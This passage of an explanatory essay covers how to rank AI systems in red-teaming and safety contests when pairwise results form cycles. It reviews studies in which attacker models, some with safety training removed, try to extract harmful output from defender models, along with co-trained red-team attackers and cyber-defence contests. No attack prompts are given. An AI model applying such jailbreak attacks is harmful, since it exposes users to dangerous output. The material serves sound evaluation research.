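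The size of the cyclic part also depends on the scale. Results that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly have no cyclic part when measured in log-odds, but usually have one when measured in margins. An organiser should therefore use this test to judge whether ratings are an adequate summary, and the weakest-link test to support a claim that a cycle is real.

In Singh and Davidov's data on American professional basketball, their test rejected the model that gives each team a single rating in all nine seasons they examined. They also listed the teams that belonged to cycles, including twelve in the 2023–24 season. For these lists, they counted any share of at least 50% as a win, although two teams meet only a few times a season. Many of the cycles could therefore be due to chance, even if the overall misfit is not. The lists also changed considerably from season to season.

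### Consistency within a run and agreement between runs

Repeating the whole contest is a more direct check. A real cycle should return in the second run, while a chance cycle will often disappear. Pokharel and colleagues show why the coefficient of consistency cannot replace this check. If a judge picks a random order for each run and answers every comparison by that order, it is perfectly consistent within each run, but its rankings are unrelated from run to run. The coefficient is low for a judge that always gives the same cyclic answers, even though that judge produces the same ranking every time.

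The researchers tested three small language models as judges of who should receive scarce help. In three datasets, the models compared homeless people or families two at a time for housing, and in a fourth they compared emergency patients for treatment. The researchers measured consistency within a run by the coefficient, and agreement between runs by Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

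Llama had the highest coefficient in all four datasets. Qwen had the highest agreement between runs in all four, but the lowest coefficient in three. The third model, a version of DeepSeek, was usually in between. Each run of the full datasets used a random 40% of the pairs, so some of the disagreement between runs came from the choice of pairs rather than from changes in the models' answers.

Agreement between runs also depends on the amount of data. In simulated tournaments with a coefficient of 0.5, the correlation between two runs was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100. Pokharel and colleagues therefore advise checking the coefficient on a small complete set of comparisons first. More comparisons will help if the coefficient is high but the runs disagree, but they argue that no amount of extra data will help if it is low.

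That last piece of advice does not apply directly to safety contests, because Pokharel and colleagues' additional data are comparisons of new pairs, whereas a contest organiser can repeat the same pairing hundreds of times. If the coefficient is low because chance reversed the results of close pairings, repeating them will raise it. If it stays low and the same cycles recur, they are probably real.

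### Carrying the uncertainty into the ranking

Most organisers can't afford to run the whole contest again, but they can approximate a repeat by resampling the contests they have, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. For each pair, draw contests at random from the recorded ones, putting each back after drawing it, until there are as many as before. If contests share prompts or attack methods, draw whole groups of them, and use the same groups for every pair that shares them.
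2. Build a new pairwise matrix and apply the ranking method to it.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often each system takes each position. If several orders tie, divide the count equally among them.

For the four-system example with 200 independent contests per pair, Kemeny's method gives approximately these results:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94% | 5% | 0% | under 1% |
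| A | under 1% | 94% | 5% | 0% |
| B | 0% | under 1% | 88% | 12% |
| D | 5% | 0% | 6% | 88% |

About 88% of the resamples give the published order, C, A, B, D. D is usually last, but it comes first about as often as third, because the next-best orders put it in one of those two places. An average position for D would hide this. The ten-point gap between the best order and the runner-up shows how many contests would have to change to displace the best order, while resampling shows how likely such a change is.

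Copeland's method ranks A and B tied for first, with C and D tied below them, in about 91% of resamples. In about 7%, D beats B and replaces it in the tie for first. In the remaining 2%, B and D tie head-to-head, which leaves A alone in first.

With 20 contests per pair and the same percentages, Copeland's method gives the same ranking in only about 40% of resamples, and C, A, B, D is the sole Kemeny order in fewer than half. An organiser with so little data should not present either ranking as settled.

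Resampling also works for a single cycle. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how roundworms choose between odours, drew 10,000 random versions of each group of three preferences and reported how often the group was consistent or cyclic. In the four-system example, A, B and C form a cycle in more than 99.9% of resamples with 200 contests per pair and in about 81% with 20.

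A stable ranking is therefore not evidence against a cycle. With 200 contests per pair, C comes first in 94% of the Kemeny orders, but it loses to both B and D in nearly every resample. The 94% measures how reliably the method returns the same answer, not the probability that C is the best system. Resampling also repeats any consistent error by the judge, so a cycle caused by that error would look just as real.

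## Do contests between AI systems produce real cycles?

No one has yet established whether safety contests between AI systems produce real cycles. The published results of the Nova challenge and Security Arena contain none, but those contests compared at most five systems on a side. None of the larger safety studies discussed here tested for cycles in an adequately sampled matrix of pairwise results. Researchers comparing language models on ordinary tasks have looked for cycles directly and found many in small samples but few or none in large ones.

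### Success rates and the capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and defender. The attackers were 22 openly available models whose safety training the researchers had removed so they would not refuse. The 29 defenders were the same 22 models in their original form and seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker tried to obtain 50 kinds of harmful output from each defender, with up to 25 attempts at each. The researchers used up to four published attack methods per pair and kept the highest success rate. They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

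Averaged over all defenders, an attacker's success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Defenders with higher scores were generally harder to break, and success dropped sharply once a defender scored higher than its attacker. For each defender d, the researchers fitted the success rate of attacker a by

ln(rate / (1 − rate)) = k(d) × [c(a) − c(d)] + b(d),

where c is the log-odds of a model's exam score. The difference in brackets is the capability gap. The slope k(d) describes how quickly success rises with that gap, and b(d) sets the level at which an equally capable attacker succeeds.

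If every defender had the same k and b, and the formula fitted perfectly, cycles could not occur, because the more capable of any two systems would win every direct pairing and every vote in an indirect contest.

However, the fitted slopes range from 0.92 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 2.31 for a small Qwen model, so which defender is harder to beat can depend on the attacker. According to the fitted lines, an attacker that scores 21% on the exam succeeds 27% of the time against Qwen-2.5-72B and 45% of the time against Mistral-7B. For an attacker that scores 62%, the rates are 94% and 91%, which makes Mistral-7B the harder defender.

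Even with different slopes, a perfect fit would rule out cycles in an indirect contest. Two straight lines cross at most once, so for any two defenders, all attackers below some level of capability vote one way and all those above it vote the other way. With an odd number of attackers, the majority always includes the attacker of median capability, so every pairwise result matches that attacker's own ranking of the defenders, which cannot contain a cycle. With an even number, any majority includes both middle attackers, and the same argument works.

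Direct contests have no such guarantee, because the result depends on the slopes of both systems. But when the formula is applied to the 22 models that played both roles, using the published values and each model's exam score with and without its safety training, the predicted winners form a consistent order across all 231 pairs. A few predictions are extremely close, and reversing Qwen-2.5-7B's win over Mistral-7B (81% against 80%) would create a cycle with Vicuna-13B. The fitted part of the data therefore gives little reason to expect cycles, and even less reason to expect lopsided ones.

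### What the fit leaves unexplained

The results do not follow the lines exactly. On average, the capability gap accounts for 64% of the variation in log-odds among attackers facing the same defender. Judging by the published slopes and scores, a typical miss would turn a predicted 50% into about 30% or 70%. With 50 requests per pair, the standard error of a 50% rate is about 7 points, so chance probably explains only a small part of the misses at middling rates.

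Some of the remainder cannot cause a cycle either, because an attacker that is better than expected from its exam score has more success against every defender. A cycle can arise when particular attackers do unusually well or badly against particular defenders. Panfilov and colleagues do not separate these two effects, but they did find that some attack methods work better against certain defenders. Two of the four methods were weaker overall but did better against the more robust models. Taking the best method for each pair probably hides some of that variation.

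The fit is also poorest for defenders that matter in a safety contest. It explains 41% to 52% of the variation for the three Llama-2 models, which were unusually hard to break for their capability, and 44% to 55% for four closed reasoning models. The closed models faced only less capable attackers and did not attack, so their results provide no evidence about direct contests.

Panfilov and colleagues published the individual success rates as heatmaps and did not count cycles in them. Such a count would be worthwhile, but it could establish a cycle only for these 22 attackers. In a cycle of three defenders, the weakest result can have at most 14 of the 22 attackers' votes, and chance would produce a majority at least that large 14% of the time.

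### A defender's score depends on its attacker

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) provide evidence from a different kind of contest. CAGE Challenge 4 simulates an attack on a company's computer network. The defending programs lose points when simulated users cannot work, services become unavailable or the attacker does damage, so a score closer to zero is better. The researchers ran two defenders with publicly available code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, through the same 100 episodes against two scripted attackers: the challenge's standard attacker and one they designed to concentrate on doing damage.

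| Average score | Standard attacker | Damage-focused attacker |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |

H-MARL's loss was about six times as large against the second attacker. An indirect contest can produce a cycle only if results depend to some extent on the opponent, since the attackers' votes would otherwise be unanimous.

For a cycle to form, the attackers must also disagree about the order of the defenders, and here they agree. Both defenders' losses were about six times as large against the second attacker, so H-MARL stayed ahead and won both votes. These data could not have formed a cycle anyway, because they cover only two defenders.

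The audit also found several obstacles to building a larger matrix from published CAGE 4 scores. Against the standard attacker, H-MARL led by 51 points, but 40 of these came from a one-point penalty for each command to restore a machine. The challenge's published reward tables do not list this penalty. An evaluator who considers it irrelevant would put the lead at about 11 points.

Chance can also change close results. The evaluation script fixes the random events in the simulated network but not the defender's own random choices. Two runs of an identical defender on the same episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart. Retraining adds more variation. When the researchers trained KEEP three times from scratch with a repaired version of its training program, its average scores ranged from −190 to −317. A result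 for one trained copy of KEEP may therefore not hold for another.

Rice and colleagues examined five published tables that compare CAGE 4 systems and found that none gave all the details needed to make its scores comparable. Combining such tables could easily create a cycle. A could rank ahead of B in one table, B ahead of C in a second, and C ahead of A in a third, with each table based on different testing conditions. That cycle would come from the differences in conditions and might not appear in a contest with one set of rules.

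### An early argument from the spread of results

In an earlier study, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that red-teaming has a strongly cyclic structure. They trained attackers and defenders against each other over 15 iterations. Each iteration added a new attacker, trained against a mixture of the existing defenders, and a new defender trained in the same way. Both sides used a language model with three billion parameters, and each conversation had three rounds.

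During training, the variation in the results first rose and then fell. Ma and colleagues linked this to the "spinning top" hypothesis from game theory, that many complex games are most cyclic among strategies of middling strength. A diagram of such a game, with weak strategies at the bottom and strong ones at the top, is widest in the middle, like a spinning top.

However, the spread of results is poor evidence for cycles. Suppose three attackers have success rates of 10%, 30% and 50% against the best defender, and each attacker's rate is 10 points higher against the second defender and 20 points higher against the third. The rates range from 10% to 70%, but every attacker ranks the defenders in the same order, so there is no cycle. The three-attacker example in the first section has a complete cycle, although its rates range only from 10% to 30%. Even without cycles, variation could rise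 during training because some versions improve before others, and fall once the others catch up.

Much of the study's other evidence fits a consistent order. Later attackers generally did better than earlier ones, and later defenders were harder to break. The attackers' success rate against an untrained defender rose from 40% to 70% as they improved. Training the defenders cut an untrained attacker's success rate from 40% to nearly zero.

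Ma and colleagues found signs of specialisation. A defender trained against one fixed attacker beat that attacker but lost to an attacker trained against many defenders. Similarly, an attacker trained against one fixed defender beat that defender but lost to a defender trained against many attackers. These four results form two separate chains, neither of which returns to its start. Specialists like these could help form a cycle in a larger contest, but the researchers did not count cycles, so their study does not show that red-teaming results are cyclic.

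### Many cycles with five questions

Liu and colleagues found the highest frequency of cycles. They tested ranking methods on 3,600 small contests, each with seven language models, five questions and one AI judge, and cycles of three models appeared in 34.7% of them. The researchers had divided 63 models by ability into nine groups of seven. The share of contests with these cycles ranged from 22% for the weakest group to 41% for the models ranked 43rd to 49th.

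The judge scored each answer separately, so its scores for any single question ranked the seven systems, possibly with ties, and could not form a cycle. The cycles appeared only when the researchers combined the rankings from five questions, as in Condorcet's paradox.

Chance produces many cycles when there are so few questions, and even more when the systems are as closely matched in ability as these are. If each of the five questions ranked the systems in a random order without ties, any three systems would form a cycle about 7% of the time. Seven systems contain 35 groups of three, so on average 2.4 groups would form a cycle. Finding at least one cycle in 34.7% of contests is therefore no evidence that the systems truly beat one another in a circle.

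Even so, some of the cycles may be real. Real cycles should reappear on other questions, but the published percentages do not show whether these did.

### No cycles among four models

*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found no cycles. Four models read 253 exchanges between investors and Japanese companies and classified each company's reply on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. Human annotators had already labelled the replies, so no AI judge was involved. The researchers used five versions of the instructions and three randomness settings, and scored each set of answers by three measures of accuracy. Each of the 45 combinations counted as one vote between each pair of models.

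Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other three models in 67% to 82% of the combinations. GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 in 64% to 69%, and Gemini beat Qwen3 in 60%. These results contain no cycle, since they all fit the ranking Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen3.

This is weak evidence that cycles are rare. Claude was a Condorcet winner, so only the other three models could have formed a cycle. Even if coin tosses had decided the contests among those three, there would have been a 75% chance of no cycle. Their accuracy on the main version of the test was close, at 56.1%, 55.3% and 54.2%, and Chang and colleagues could not reliably tell them apart.

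The 45 votes also contain less information than 45 independent votes would, because they all rest on the same 253 replies and each set of answers supplied three votes, one for each way the researchers scored it. Still, the study shows that changes in instructions and scoring need not create a cycle, at least when one model is clearly ahead.

### When the judge contradicts itself

Some cycles come from the judge. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used AlpacaEval, where an AI judge reads two models' answers to the same instruction and chooses the better one. When the judge compares answers from models A, B and C to one instruction, two at a time, it can prefer A's to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. In the contests with five questions, by contrast, every question gave a consistent order.

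The researchers chose four groups of three models, with large or small differences in ability between neighbours. For each group, they measured how often the judge's preferences on an instruction formed a cycle or a similar contradiction:

| Difference between first and second | Difference between second and third | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
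| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle among three models 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to that rate in every group of models it judged. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles much less often, and its rate was highest when all three models were similar.

A major cause was position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, swapping the two answers reversed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more stable. Averaging preferences over both positions, instead of placing the answers at random, reduced the number of contradictions by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

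GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where the position made no difference, so position bias was not the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs when the answers are similar in quality. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of contradictions, and so did allowing it to declare ties. A checklist of criteria helped slightly.

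Most of these contradictions disappeared when the researchers combined all the instructions. They compared 20 models in every possible pair, and GPT-4-Turbo judged each comparison twice, with the answers' positions swapped. The 1,140 groups of three models contained no cycles. A few cycles appeared when GPT-4-Turbo judged each comparison only once, with the positions chosen at random. So the same models and instructions can give a consistent matrix or a cyclic one, depending on how carefully the organiser uses the judge.

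The choice of opponent affected the rankings even though the results contained no cycles. When the researchers ranked the 20 models by their win rates against a single baseline model, only 20% kept the same position whichever model served as the baseline.

### Removing questions that produce cycles

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, tried to reduce cycles before ranking the models. They took 80 questions from MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark with eight categories, and had GPT-5.2 rephrase each one in four ways. For each of the 400 versions, including the originals, an AI judge compared every pair of 20 models. The researchers counted cycles of three and four models, ignoring those made up only of ties. They kept the 25 versions with the fewest cycles out of the 50 in each category, then repeatedly drew 20 of these and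 ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry method.

Filtering reduces the number of cycles by design, so a lower count would not prove that the ranking had improved. Huang and colleagues therefore measured its distance from the Chatbot Arena ranking, which rests on human votes. A distance of 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse:

| Average distance from the Arena ranking | GPT-5 as judge | Prometheus as judge |
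|---|---|---|
| Keep the versions with the fewest cycles | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Keep all versions | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Keep all versions and rank by wins | 0.065 | 0.074 |

The filter improved the average with both judges, but not in every category. With GPT-5, for example, it helped in five of the eight categories, including writing and information extraction, but made the ranking worse in humanities. Ranking by number of wins achieved part of the improvement, and most of it with Prometheus, without discarding any questions.

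A large number of cycles on a question can be a sign that the judge is guessing. Individual versions with more cycles generally produced rankings further from the Arena's. But filtering out questions with many cycles can also remove those where the cycles reflect real differences between models. In a safety contest, a scenario might produce cycles because each attacker exploits a different weakness. Removing that scenario would make the results look more consistent but hide information that a buyer needs.

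Another result suggests that strong cycles were uncommon once the judgements were combined. Huang and colleagues fitted one rating per model to some of the comparisons and used the ratings to predict others. Even without filtering, the ratings predicted GPT-5's new judgements very slightly better than each pair's earlier win rate did. If large, stable cycles had been common, the win rates should have predicted better, provided that there were enough comparisons to estimate them. However, the researchers' other checks produced at least two warnings about the rating model in two of the eight categories, so a single rating was not always adequate.

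### Do these results apply to safety contests?

The studies of AI judges may exaggerate the risk of cycles in one respect. In a typical red-team contest, the judge decides whether a single attack succeeded rather than choosing between two defenders' answers, so it cannot contradict itself as GPT-3.5-Turbo did when it compared three answers in pairs. Errors in separate verdicts can still reverse the result of a close pairing, and a consistent bias towards one style of answer can affect every contest in which that style appears.

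Ordinary chatbot comparisons may also understate the risk of cycles. Two chatbots that answer the same question do not act on each other, whereas an attacker can adapt to the defender it faces. Security Arena's defenders had different weaknesses, and the attackers that Ma and colleagues trained could specialise. Consistent results for 20 chatbots therefore do not imply that the same defenders would be safest against all 20 attackers in a safety contest.

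To answer this directly, researchers need a safety contest in which every attacker meets every defender often enough to measure each result. They could start with the success rates behind the heatmaps of Panfilov and colleagues, count the cycles, and resample the 50 requests to see which cycles remain. The same check would work on full matrices from other cyber contests or from games in which models try to deceive one another.

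## What can be published when no single order is justified?

If the results contain a cycle that is unlikely to be due to chance, an organiser can still publish more than the raw results. For example, they can rank groups of systems instead of single systems, give each system a weight, or choose an order that answers a narrower question than which system is best.

### Tiers

The Smith set, or top cycle, is the smallest group of systems whose members all beat every system outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set. To rank all the systems in tiers, the organiser removes the Smith set, finds the Smith set of the remaining systems, and repeats. If no pair is tied, these tiers are the blocks from the section on Copeland's method, and each is either a single system or a cycle. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) notes this when it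 divides a language model's possible answers in the same way.

The organiser can find a tier with little work by starting with the systems that have the highest Copeland score, then adding every system that a system already in the tier failed to beat, until no more systems qualify. In Security Arena, Opus 4.6 beat both of its opponents, so it forms the first tier alone. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied, so they share the second tier.

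Tiers are neutral and never need a tie-break, but they can be uninformative. In the four-system example, A and B have the highest Copeland score. A lost to C, so C joins their tier, and C lost to D, so D joins too, which puts all four systems in one tier. This is accurate, but a buyer learns only that no system or group is clearly ahead.

*On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (2026) treats the size of the Smith set as a measure of consensus, since a small set means a clear top tier and a large one means widespread cycles. But large sets arise easily. If coin tosses decided every pairing, four systems would all share one tier 38% of the time, and ten systems would 96% of the time. One new entrant can also merge several tiers. If A beat B and C, and B beat C, there are three tiers. If D then enters, beats A and loses to C, all four systems share one tier.

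An organiser can make the boundaries between tiers more reliable by counting inconclusive pairings as ties, so that every system in a higher tier has clearly beaten every system in a lower one. This makes the tiers larger, and if each system is only slightly better than the next, they may all end up in one tier even though the first clearly beat the last.

*Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (2026) points out that ranking systems and identifying a leading group are different tasks. It also considers a smaller leading group, the uncovered set, which consists of the systems that no other system covers. One system covers another if it beat that system and every system that system beat. In the four-system example, B covers D because B beat both D and C, the only system D beat. The uncovered set is therefore A, B and C. But B won only 55% of its contests with D, which could easily be luck, so B's win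 is a weak reason to exclude D.

### Ranked pairs and Schulze's method

An organiser who needs a full order may prefer a method whose ranking is less affected by entering near-copies of a system. Two such methods are ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, and Markus Schulze's method, published in 2011. Both use margins, as Kemeny's does, put any Condorcet winner first, and rank systems in a higher tier above those in a lower one.

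Take the cycle from the earlier discussion of near-copies, in which B beat C by 20 points, C beat A by 16 and A beat B by 10. Ranked pairs works through the results from the largest margin to the smallest:

1. Accept B's win over C (20 points).
2. Accept C's win over A (16 points), which is compatible with the first.
3. Reject A's win over B (10 points), because it would complete a cycle.

The accepted results give the order B, C, A.

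Schulze's method compares chains of wins. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and one system ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back:

| Pair | Strongest chain from the first | Strongest chain back |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | B–C, 20 | C–A–B, 10 |
| C and A | C–A, 16 | A–B–C, 10 |
| B and A | B–C–A, 16 | A–B, 10 |

The order is again B, C, A, which is also the Kemeny order.

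The methods give different rankings when B2, an exact copy of B, enters. As shown earlier, A then rises to sole first place under Kemeny's and Copeland's methods. Ranked pairs, unlike Kemeny's method, never adds margins. It accepts the wins of B and B2 over C, then C's win over A, and rejects A's wins over B and B2. In Schulze's method, a chain through B2 is no stronger than the same chain through B. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method therefore put B and B2 in a tie for first, followed by C and then A.

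Ranked pairs and Schulze's method can disagree when there are four or more systems. In the four-system example, ranked pairs gives the Kemeny order, C, A, B, D, but Schulze's method gives C, A, D, B. It puts D above B because the chain D–C–A–B has a strength of 30 points, while the strongest chain from B to D has a strength of 24. B's developer could fairly object, since B beat D in their direct contests. A Kemeny order never places a system immediately above one that beat it.

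Equal margins still cause ties. Suppose A beat B by 20 points, B beat C by 4 and C beat A by 4. Ranked pairs accepts A's win over B but can accept only one of the other two results, and their margins are equal, so the method doesn't determine which. Schulze's method puts A above B but ties C with both of them. If all three margins are equal, ranked pairs allows three orders and Schulze's method ties all three systems.

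Such ties are common in indirect contests with few attackers, because only a few different margins are possible. Drawing lots can also undo the protection against copies, because a developer with two tied entries has two chances in the draw. Lanctot and colleagues broke ties with small random changes to the scores but mention a more principled random scheme that preserves this protection.

### Maximal lotteries

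The probabilistic method that Lanctot and colleagues favour, maximal lotteries, gives each system a weight, which is the probability of choosing it in a two-player game. Each player secretly chooses a system. If one chooses A and the other chooses B, the first player receives A's margin over B from the second. In a cycle, a player who always chose the same system would lose to an opponent who chose the system that beats it, so both players must vary their choices at random. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities with which a player does not lose on average, whatever the opponent chooses. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984.

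In the cycle from the section on Kemeny's method, A beat B by 20 points, B beat C by 10 and C beat A by 4. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing each system. The average result against each possible choice by the opponent must be zero:

- against A: 4c − 20b = 0
- against B: 20a − 10c = 0
- against C: 10b − 4a = 0

The weights are therefore in the ratio 10 : 4 : 20, or 29% for A, 12% for B and 59% for C.

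C has the largest weight, although Kemeny's method ranks it last. In a cycle of three, each system's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. C's weight is large because A beat B heavily, which makes B, the only system that beats C, a risky choice in the game. If A had beaten B by 40 points instead of 20, C's weight would have risen to 74% without any change in C's own results. The weights describe how to play the game, so an organiser should not use them to rank the systems by strength.

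In the four-system example, the weights are 55% for D, 25% for C, 20% for A and 0% for B, even though D is last in the Kemeny order and B is joint first on Copeland scores. Keeping only the systems with positive weight would exclude B, whereas keeping only the uncovered set would exclude D. Both ways of narrowing the tier are neutral, so an organiser who uses one has to explain why they chose it.

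Maximal lotteries give a Condorcet winner 100% of the weight. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives each system in a symmetric cycle one third, so there is no tie to break, and notes that adding copies of one system leaves the weights of unrelated systems unchanged. A buyer who can send each request to a randomly chosen system could also use the weights as probabilities, since no single rival would beat that mixture on average. But this guarantee only compares the mixture with its rivals, so if every system fails often, the mixture will too.

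A small change in who votes can also change the weights a lot. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which English-speaking users prefer model 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3, each by 60 points. Spanish-speaking users agree, except that they prefer 3 to 1 by 60 points. If 49% of the users are English speakers, models 1 and 3 each get 49.5% of the weight. If 51% are, model 1 gets all the weight. The Kemeny order is 1, 2, 3 in both cases.

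Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, whose weights give the best worst-case result across a range of plausible mixtures of voters. They tested these on LMArena votes, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery gave all the weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most cautious robust lottery divided it among four models. Robust lotteries improved the win rate in the worst-served groups and reduced it modestly in the best-served ones. In a safety contest, the groups could be scenarios or kinds of attacker.

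### Repeating the lottery on AgentBench

Lanctot and colleagues also use the lottery to sort systems into ranked levels. They remove every system with a positive weight, solve the game again for the rest, and repeat. They applied this to AgentBench, a benchmark on which 25 language models each performed eight kinds of task, such as operating a database or shopping online. Each kind of task counted as one voter.

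The result was 17 levels. The top six models, led by GPT-4, each had a level to themselves. ChatGLM2 and text-bison-001 shared the seventh level, with weights of 56% and 43%. Text-davinci-002 and text-bison-001 had nearly the same overall scores on AgentBench, 1.46 and 1.39, but text-davinci-002 was one level higher because it did better on more tasks than any model below it.

Ties explain most shared levels better than cycles do, although Lanctot and colleagues interpret these levels as cycles. When exactly two systems share a level, they must have tied head to head, since otherwise a mixture of the two would lose on average to the stronger one. Six of the seven shared levels contain exactly two systems, and a tie is unsurprising with eight voters.

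The method found a cycle in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20 votes, ChatGLM-6B beat GPT4All-13B-snoozy by 2, and GPT4All beat RWKV by 2. GPT4All received 83% of the weight because the margin between the other two models was much larger than the margins in its own contests. The two 2-vote wins could easily be due to chance, so the cycle is weak evidence about the models.

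### Orders for a stated purpose

An organiser can avoid cycles by ranking the systems for one particular purpose. Suppose three attackers have these success rates against three defenders:

| Attack success rate | Defender A | Defender B | Defender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker X | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Attacker Y | 10% | 30% | 5% |
| Attacker Z | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Worst rate | 25% | 30% | 40% |
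| Average weighted by expected threats | 14.5% | 21% | 11.5% |

If each attacker votes for the defender it broke less often, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The scores in the last two rows, like plain averages, cannot produce a cycle, and here both rank the three defenders without ties.

Ranking the defenders by worst rate gives the order A, B, C. This reflects a value judgement that one serious weakness outweighs any number of good results elsewhere. It suits a buyer whose opponents can try several attackers and keep using the best one. Adding copies of an attacker has no effect, but a new attacker can raise a defender's worst rate but never lower it, so that rate depends on how thoroughly the organiser searched for strong attackers. Each worst rate also comes from a single match-up of 200 contests, so A's 5-point lead over B could be luck.

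Focusing on the hardest cases can discard most of the data. Nash averaging, which *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes as similar to maximal lotteries, did this when Lanctot and colleagues applied it to AgentBench. It based the ranking on two of the eight tasks, with 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 therefore tied for first with GPT-3.5-turbo, which it had beaten head to head.

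The last row of the table assumes that 10% of real attacks will resemble X, 60% Y and 30% Z. C's average is then 0.1 × 40 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5%, and the order is C, A, B, although C was last by worst rate. Ranking by this average reflects the value judgement that the expected number of failures matters, and that a failure against a rare attacker counts no more than one against a common attacker. The order also depends on the forecast, since moving nine percentage points of weight from Y to X would put A ahead of C.

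A plain average also involves this judgement, because it gives all the attackers equal importance. Khalaf and colleagues point out that leaderboard scores also implicitly fix how much each group of users and each task counts. An organiser can instead publish the table and let buyers enter their own weights.

### Should attackers be represented like users?

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* proposes handling disagreement among voters in another way, by seeking a locally stable ranking. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer the same model outside the top k to every model in it. For a top three, this means that no more than a third of users prefer the same excluded model to all three.

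In the paper's example, 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% have the reverse order. A Bradley-Terry ranking matches the majority's order, so its top three are a, b and c. The 40% prefer f to all three, which breaks the condition. The paper also constructs a second population with the same pairwise results, in which every user's favourite is in the top three. Pairwise results are therefore not enough to determine whether a ranking leaves a large group unrepresented.

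The proposed method builds a list in rounds, each time choosing models that suit users the earlier choices served poorly. In simulations based on LMArena data for 20 models, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the condition for some top-four and top-five lists, while the new rankings met it at every length.

A representative list makes sense for users, who can each pick the model they like from the top. It is less suitable when the voters are attackers. A defender that 40% of attackers find hardest to break and 60% find easiest should rank high on such a list. But a buyer who deployed it would face both groups, and so has no reason to give each group a fair share of the list.

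The idea could still help a buyer who plans to use several defenders and can send each kind of threat to the one that handles it best. It would not resolve the cycle in the table above. Each defender is the hardest to break for just one of the three attackers, so all six possible orders are locally stable. The method does not apply to direct contests, because they have no voters with complete rankings.

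### A reporting format

Whichever summary an organiser prefers, readers need enough information to check it and to calculate another. For the four-system example, assuming 200 independent contests per pair, a report could contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Full matrix | All six results, with both attack success rates for each pair |
| Contest counts | 200 per pair, 1,200 in total, with the number of different prompts and of contests that broke down |
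| Cycles found | A–B–C and A–D–C, both well supported; A–B–D–C, which depends on B's 55% win over D and could be due to chance |
| Tiers | One, containing all four systems |
| Copeland ranking | A and B tied for first, C and D tied for third |
| All Kemeny orders | C, A, B, D only; it overrules 54 of 250 points of margin, and the next-best order overrules 64 |
| Stability | About 88% of resamples give the same Kemeny order |
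| Tie-break used | None |

In a direct contest, the two attack success rates show whether a system won by attacking or by defending. In an indirect contest, the organiser should publish every attacker's success rate against every defender, since the pairwise matrix alone doesn't show which attackers rank the defenders differently. The number of contests matters because a few results can decide the top places. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports this problem in rankings of language models. The organiser should also state how it counted contests that broke down, since this choice changed one defender's rank in the Nova challenge.

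If there are too many Kemeny orders to print, the report can give their number and the placements they all share. If a tie-break was necessary, the report should name it, state whether the organiser chose it before the contest, and also show the tied result. A contest with one prize may still need a single winner, and for the four-system example the announcement could read: "No system beat all the others. C wins under Kemeny's method, the method set in the rules before the contest."
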